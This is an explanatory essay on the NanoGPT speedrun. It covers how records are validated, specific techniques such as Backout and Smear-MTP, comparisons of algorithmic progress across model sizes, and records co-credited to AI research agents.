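The rule compares a script with the target, not with the previous record, so when a record has a wide margin, the next entrant can use it up by cutting steps, without improving anything. Dial suspected that part of Snoo's gain came this way, since the record before it had a mean loss of 2.9191. acutkosky's reruns support this. On that machine, the previous script took 1,422.9 seconds and Snoo about 1,418.5, but Snoo finished with a loss 0.0003 higher. In acutkosky's tests of smoothed updates, 20 extra steps and a slightly lower learning rate reduced the loss by 0.0004. At that rate,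 a difference of 0.0003 corresponds to roughly 15 steps, or about four seconds, which is nearly all of Snoo's gain.

Snoo did better when combined with the smoothed updates. Adding it, with a little retuning, cut the time from 1,411.0 to 1,405.7 seconds and lowered the loss by 0.0002 across 160 runs of each script.

Even well-tested times can be compared fairly only if they come from the same machine running the same software. The 5,640-step Snoo script took over 14 seconds longer on acutkosky's machine than on dominikkallusky's, which is more time than Snoo or any later record saved. acutkosky did not know why. Software may contribute, since acutkosky used PyTorch 2.8 and snimu had used a development version of 2.9 in August.

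Because reruns cost so much, dominikkallusky asked whether the Medium track should require PyTorch's deterministic algorithms. Normally a GPU may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding errors grow over thousands of steps, so the final loss differs between runs. With deterministic algorithms, the same script would always give the same result on the same system, and one run would be enough. Dial had tried them on the Small track and found that training was much slower and the loss followed a different path, so a change that helped in deterministic runs could hurt in ordinary ones.

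He also worried that entrants would fit every setting to the validation set. With the usual variation between runs, a script whose true mean is 2.9205 still finishes below 2.92 about one time in four. If every run of a script gave the same result, an entrant could make trivial changes until one version happened to fall below the target, and rerunning that version would only repeat the lucky result.

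### Backout and the choice of a layer

October's record, between the combined script and Smear-MTP, shows how such fitting can happen even with randomness. The script multiplies the output of layer 11 by a learned weight and adds it to the final output just before the head (snimu, 2025, *modded nanogpt backout*). The weight averaged −0.279 over 22 runs, so the model subtracts layer 11's output. Dial's explanation is that whatever a layer adds to a token's vector stays there until the end and affects the prediction, even if its main use is to inform later layers. Subtracting it at the end leaves the layer free to only inform later layers.

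snimu tested this by distorting layer 11's output so that the model could no longer subtract it exactly. A mild distortion removed the gain and a harsher one made the loss worse still, as Dial's explanation predicts. Blocking the direct gradient to layer 11 also removed the gain, but snimu could not decide which way that result pointed. Dial quickly reproduced the technique on the Small track, which is good evidence that it works at more than one size.

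snimu had picked layer 11 by trying each layer once and keeping the best. Dozens of further runs subtracted several layers at a time, and the fastest of them beat the record by 0.34 seconds. snimu dismissed that result as p-hacking, because the best of many single runs is likely to be a lucky one.

Reruns can reveal a lucky run of this sort, but they always use the same validation text. A layer or learning rate that happens to suit those 10.5 million tokens will pass every time. Dial acknowledges that some fitting to this text has already happened. With so much text, the advantage from any one choice is probably tiny, but several of these records beat the target by less than 0.0005. The rules don't require scoring the finished models on fresh FineWeb text, which would show how much of the progress carries over.

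### Smear-MTP

Dial had earlier gained time on the Small track by mixing a little of the previous token's embedding into each token's own. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the model learned an average weight of 0.07 for the previous token. Smear-MTP does something similar at the other end of the model. Just before the head, it replaces each position's final vector h with

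h′(t) = h(t) + λh(t−1)

where λ is a single learned number. MTP stands for multi-token prediction. Since h(t−1) now contributes to the prediction at position t as well as its own, training pushes the model to prepare for the token after next.

Over 26 runs, the mean time was 1,374.7 seconds, 9.9 seconds less than the 1,384.6 for Backout. The script reduced the number of steps from 5,550 to 5,535, and at 249.5 milliseconds each, those 15 steps account for only 3.7 seconds of the difference. The other 6.2 seconds came from faster steps, although the new code adds work to every step.

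snimu put the faster steps down to random variation. In a direct comparison, however, Smear-MTP was again faster than the old script. Dial had seen extra computation speed up steps on H100s before, and suggested that the new code happens to lead PyTorch's compiler to more efficient kernels. In that case the old script had been wasting time, and someone could recover it without Smear-MTP. The effect may be specific to this script, since in a simpler model with about a billion parameters Smear-MTP made steps slightly slower.

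The saving of 15 steps is also doubtful. Backout's mean loss was 2.9194, and by the rough measure from acutkosky's tests, stopping it 15 steps sooner would have raised that to about 2.9197, still below the target. Snimu's side-by-side runs are better evidence that Smear-MTP helps, because it had the lower loss after the same number of steps, both on the Medium track and in the billion-parameter model.

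If it does improve learning, nobody knows why. Dial first proposed that attention blurs neighbouring positions together, biasing each position towards the previous one's prediction, and that a negative λ would subtract the bias. But λ started negative and ended positive in all 26 runs, which seems to rule this out. snimu suggested that multi-token prediction helps training in general, and that the model can use spare capacity on easy tokens to prepare for the next prediction. Dial doubted this because λ stays so close to zero that the model could hardly help the next prediction without spoiling the current one. He had found no clear improvement on an old version of the Small script. snimu did not record λ in the billion-parameter run, so it is unknown whether λ follows the same course in a larger model.

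## What the two tracks together say about algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a given result. The speedrun is convenient for measuring it because the text, hardware and target stay fixed. Comparing the two tracks can also show whether the same ideas save as much computation in a larger model.

### Similar speedups at two sizes

| Period | Small track (minutes) | Speedup | Medium track (minutes) | Speedup |
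|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 45 → 2.992 | 15.0 | 348 → 29.3 | 11.9 |
| Mid-January to autumn 2025 | 2.992 → 2.345 | 1.28 | 29.3 → 22.91 | 1.28 |
| Whole period | 45 → 2.345 | 19.2 | 348 → 22.91 | 15.2 |

The two tracks' speedups match at 1.28 partly by luck. During the period, the new timing rules and a newer PyTorch added about five seconds to the Small track's 21st record. Without those extra seconds, the Small track's speedup is 1.31. Medium entrants could still use coordinate-descent tuning. If it saves 1.7% of a Medium run, as it did on the Small track, the Medium speedup without it is about 1.26.

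The gains also came at different times. The Medium track got 1.20 of its 1.28 by late April, when Jordan's scaled-up script was new and nobody had tuned it for the larger model. The Small track had already been through that stage. It improved by 2% in January, did not improve again until late May, and made most of its progress from July on.

The Medium track also received less effort. From mid-January to autumn, 16 people shared credit for 21 new Small records and nine for 13 Medium records. Each Medium run took about ten times as much GPU time as a Small run. With equal effort, the Medium track might have gained more.

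The two measurements are also not independent, so some similarity between their totals is expected. The Medium track's 11.9-fold jump came from copying the Small script, and ideas later moved in both directions. Backout went from the Medium track to the Small one in October 2025, and Smear-MTP resembles a trick that Dial had used on the Small track.

### The Small track since October 2025

The comparison stops in autumn 2025 because the known Medium records end there. Times on the Small track have since fallen much further. METR counts 77 records by March 2026, with a best time of 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the baseline. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported 77.5 seconds, and Wang (2026) gave 77.34 seconds for the same result.

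*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds on 28 October 2026. This is six times faster than the previous record of 39.9 seconds and 403 times faster than Karpathy's 45 minutes.

Earlier scripts left the machine's CPUs mostly idle. Brunborg uses them to build a table of the tokens that follow each short sequence (an n-gram) in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that appears too rarely for a model to memorise. For example, the validation set contains passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, the loss is 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. Most of the total gain, however, comes from stock phrases and other ordinary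 text.

This is algorithmic progress by the usual definition, since the GPUs do far less work to reach the same loss. But the entry draws on more text than the 10 billion tokens of Karpathy's run, and a loss of 3.28 no longer means quite the same thing. The target is an average, so a model that predicts repeated passages almost perfectly can do worse on everything else and still reach it. The entry's model has probably learned less about new text than Karpathy's had at the same loss. Brunborg presents the time as the new world record, though it is debatable whether a table built mostly from text outside the training run respects the rule against altering the training stream.

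### Fewer operations, or faster ones?

A script can save time by doing less arithmetic or by doing the same arithmetic faster. Studies of algorithmic progress usually count floating-point operations (FLOPs), so they miss the second kind of saving. In 2026 Hans Gundlach, who studies algorithmic progress, used the speedrun to find out how much they miss. He had the AI systems Claude and Codex estimate each record's training tokens and FLOPs from the published material, then compared the estimates with the recorded times.

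Over the life of the Small track, FLOPs fell almost as fast as time, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. These are estimates by language models, but a simple check points the same way. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the baseline needed 10 billion tokens and the October 2025 script needed 0.73 billion. That reduction accounts for a factor of 13.7 in the total speedup of 19.2, which leaves a factor of 1.4 for less compute per token and faster execution combined.

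Faster execution helped more than the factor of 1.1 indicates. Two PyTorch upgrades and the switch to 16-bit activations together sped up the Small track by a factor of 1.18 without removing any operations. If the net effect was only 1.1, other changes must have made the GPUs less efficient. The Medium track has clear examples, such as the extra value embeddings, which reduced the number of steps but slowed each one.

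For the Medium track, Gundlach had to start from record 2 because the baseline's log has no token count. He puts almost all the entries at around 250 million parameters, close to the 249 million estimated earlier for the layers and head of Jordan's script. Time and FLOPs differ more on this track, though he still considers FLOPs a good proxy. The difference probably arose in the first months, when YouJiacheng overlapped communication with computation and merged weight matrices. From record 8 to Smear-MTP, steps fell by 7.1% and time by only 5.1%, so the later gains came entirely from learning more per step.

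### Why the yearly rate depends on the starting date

Gundlach calculates that from 2019 to 2026, algorithmic progress at this scale reduced the FLOPs needed by a factor of 1.61 a year, with data and model size held fixed. Progress in the contest seems to have been far faster, with a 31-fold speedup in the 22 months to March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year.

The two rates describe nearly the same gain over different periods. A rate of 1.61x a year compounds to a factor of 28 over seven years, which is roughly the contest's total gain. Gundlach's rate spreads that gain over the years since OpenAI released GPT-2, while the contest's own rate spreads it over less than two years.

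It makes sense to count from 2019 because Karpathy set out to reproduce a model from that year, so the first speedrunners could use improvements that other researchers had published since. QK-norm dates from 2020, and rotary embeddings and squared ReLU from 2021. In eight months, the contest combined much of five years' progress in one script, rather than producing that much progress itself.

Once the contestants had used up these ideas, both tracks slowed down. A speedup of 1.28 between January and autumn 2025 works out to about 1.37 a year, below Gundlach's long-run average. Progress on the Small track then picked up again, with a speedup of 1.64 in the roughly five months to March 2026. The rate varies enough between periods that any figure quoted from the speedrun should include its dates.

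The long-run estimate also leaves out better data. Gundlach thinks better text, and better use of it, could add another factor of ten, raising the yearly rate to about 2.2. This is much less certain because OpenAI never published how many times it ran GPT-2 through the training text. Estimates of software speed before 2024 are uncertain too. METR notes that another analyst, Parker Whitfill, puts the total speedup since 2019 at 707 times on fixed hardware, including faster software, while Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75 times. The two still agree on FLOPs, at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

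### Where the ideas came from

METR, with help from Claude Code, classified all 77 Small records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Shallow changes include version upgrades and tuned settings, while moderate ones take some expertise to adapt. Deep changes are new or far from obvious, and a breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely, such as Muon.

Shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of 21 in the 31-fold speedup. Because speedups multiply, deeper changes account for a factor of only about 1.5. Simple changes could save a lot of time. In record 12, which cut the time by 30%, the contributor mainly adopted PyTorch's newly released FlexAttention, a sophisticated library that someone else had written.

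The figures for origin tell a similar story:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 |
| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0 |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 |

Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. A third of the later records were inventions, including a table of hashed token pairs (record 62) that cut the time by 5.3%. So the contest has moved from adopting existing techniques towards original research, though with smaller gains per idea.

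These totals probably understate the value of invention. They measure each idea by the speedup it gave when it was added, which for Muon was a factor of 1.26. In flukeskywalker's comparison on a modern architecture, Muon gave a speedup of about 1.5. METR also warns of survivorship bias, because the history omits failed ideas and so can't show how much effort a successful one takes.

### Records by AI agents

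Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Companies had built all four agents for machine-learning research. The times below come from *Modded-NanoGPT* and Brunborg.

| Small record | Agent | Change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Distributed training and skip connections | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | Fused kernel for computing the loss | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access in kernels | 0.5% |
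| 72 | Station | Higher final learning rate, short sequences first | 1.3% |

The agents' four ideas together sped up training by 4%. METR rates none of them as deep, but points out that recent human records look much the same, so four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring an attention window setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

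It is hard to say how much of this work the agents did alone. Each record has a human co-author, and the companies did not report how much computing the agents used or how many attempts failed. METR also raises the problem of contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the relevant trick in public code or papers during training.

Recursive describes a more independent system, which proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. It also checks for reward hacks (changes that improve the score without improving the training). Its time of 77.5 seconds improved on the record it started from by 2.8%. That time does not appear in Brunborg's list of records, which goes from 79.2 to 76.26 seconds.

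The separate optimizer track gives a better view of what agents do unaided. In May 2026 Prime Intellect had Claude Code and Codex do about 10,000 runs, and both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, mainly by combining and tuning methods people had already published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People then moved ahead again. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps. This closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, which implies that the record was then about 2,600 steps.

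No AI agent appears among the contributors to the 15 known Medium records. Cost may be one reason, because agents depend on running many cheap experiments. A search of 10,000 runs on the Medium track would take about 30,000 GPU-hours, or around $100,000 at 2024 prices.

### What two nearby sizes can show

Gundlach finds the gains on the two tracks remarkably similar, and slightly larger on the Small one. The two models are too close in size to support the conclusion that model size hardly affects the gains.

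The Medium baseline took 7.7 times as long as the Small one on the same hardware, so it used very roughly eight times the computation. The largest models use at least a million times more than the Medium baseline. It is unclear from the records whether the speedup fell from 19.2 to 15.2 because of the larger scale or because less effort went into the Medium track. If scale caused the drop, and the speedup keeps shrinking by the same proportion for each tenfold increase in computation, it would be about 3 at a million times the Medium scale. If the smaller effort caused it, the speedup would stay at about 15.

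Individual changes can also affect the two tracks differently even when the totals are similar. The 8-bit head helped on the Small track, but YouJiacheng removed it from the Medium script. The retuned Newton-Schulz coefficients helped only on the Medium track. Changes like these work at one size, and records from two sizes give little idea of where they stop working.

Broader research suggests that the benefit of a few ideas depends heavily on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations from 2012 to 2023 and found that most saved about the same fraction of computation at every scale. The largest gains came from two changes that save more as models grow. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The other was the Chinchilla rule, which calls for training smaller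 models on more text than earlier practice did for the same computation.

The speedrun's entrants could hardly have discovered either of them. They start with a transformer and a modest fixed target, and they keep only changes that save time at that scale, so they would discard a method that helps only in much larger models.

For training runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the experiments imply a gain of 1.58 times a year, which is close to the speedrun's 1.61, but the two rates cover different periods. The 1.58 includes the switch to transformers, which happened before the speedrun's starting point. From 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77 times. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun tricks fit the benchmark too closely or do not scale, and that the experiments probably missed some innovations.

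### Evidence from larger models

Jordan tested this directly in October 2024 by scaling up his script to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the model matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 to train. Karpathy's baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The Small record at the time was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than its own baseline, depending on which of that day's two records is used.

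Most of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in parameters, even though Jordan had simply enlarged the script. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is based on a test score and the other on a loss. The run also predates roughly 90 of the records. Jordan expects some methods not to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the softcap. He adds that nobody can fully prove that a method works "at scale", because there is always a larger model to try.

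More recent evidence comes from Karpathy's later project, nanochat. He accepts a change there only if it works in models of different depths, which should exclude tricks that suit a single size. Karpathy writes, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun. Training a nanochat model that beats the original 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests now costs about $73, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost has therefore fallen 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware became cheaper. If hardware accounts for a factor of ten, as Gundlach estimates, the remaining reduction is about 1.8-fold a year. At least some speedrun ideas evidently improve test scores as well as the loss on FineWeb.

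Of the speedrun's techniques, Muon has spread the furthest. METR notes its use in GLM-4.5 and in Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. Muon can therefore train very large models, but its use in them doesn't show how much it saves at that scale. Controlled comparisons suggest that its advantage shrinks as models grow. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which tunes each optimizer separately, found that optimizers like Muon were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

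The first of these figures fits the range of 1.3 to 1.7 from the Small track, which is a reason to take the second seriously. But such comparisons are sensitive to tuning, and the best settings change with model size. Some of the decline may therefore come from imperfect tuning of the larger models, where each trial takes more compute. Even if the decline is real, Kimi K2's developers would have had reason to choose Muon, since cutting 10% from a training run of that size saves a lot of money.
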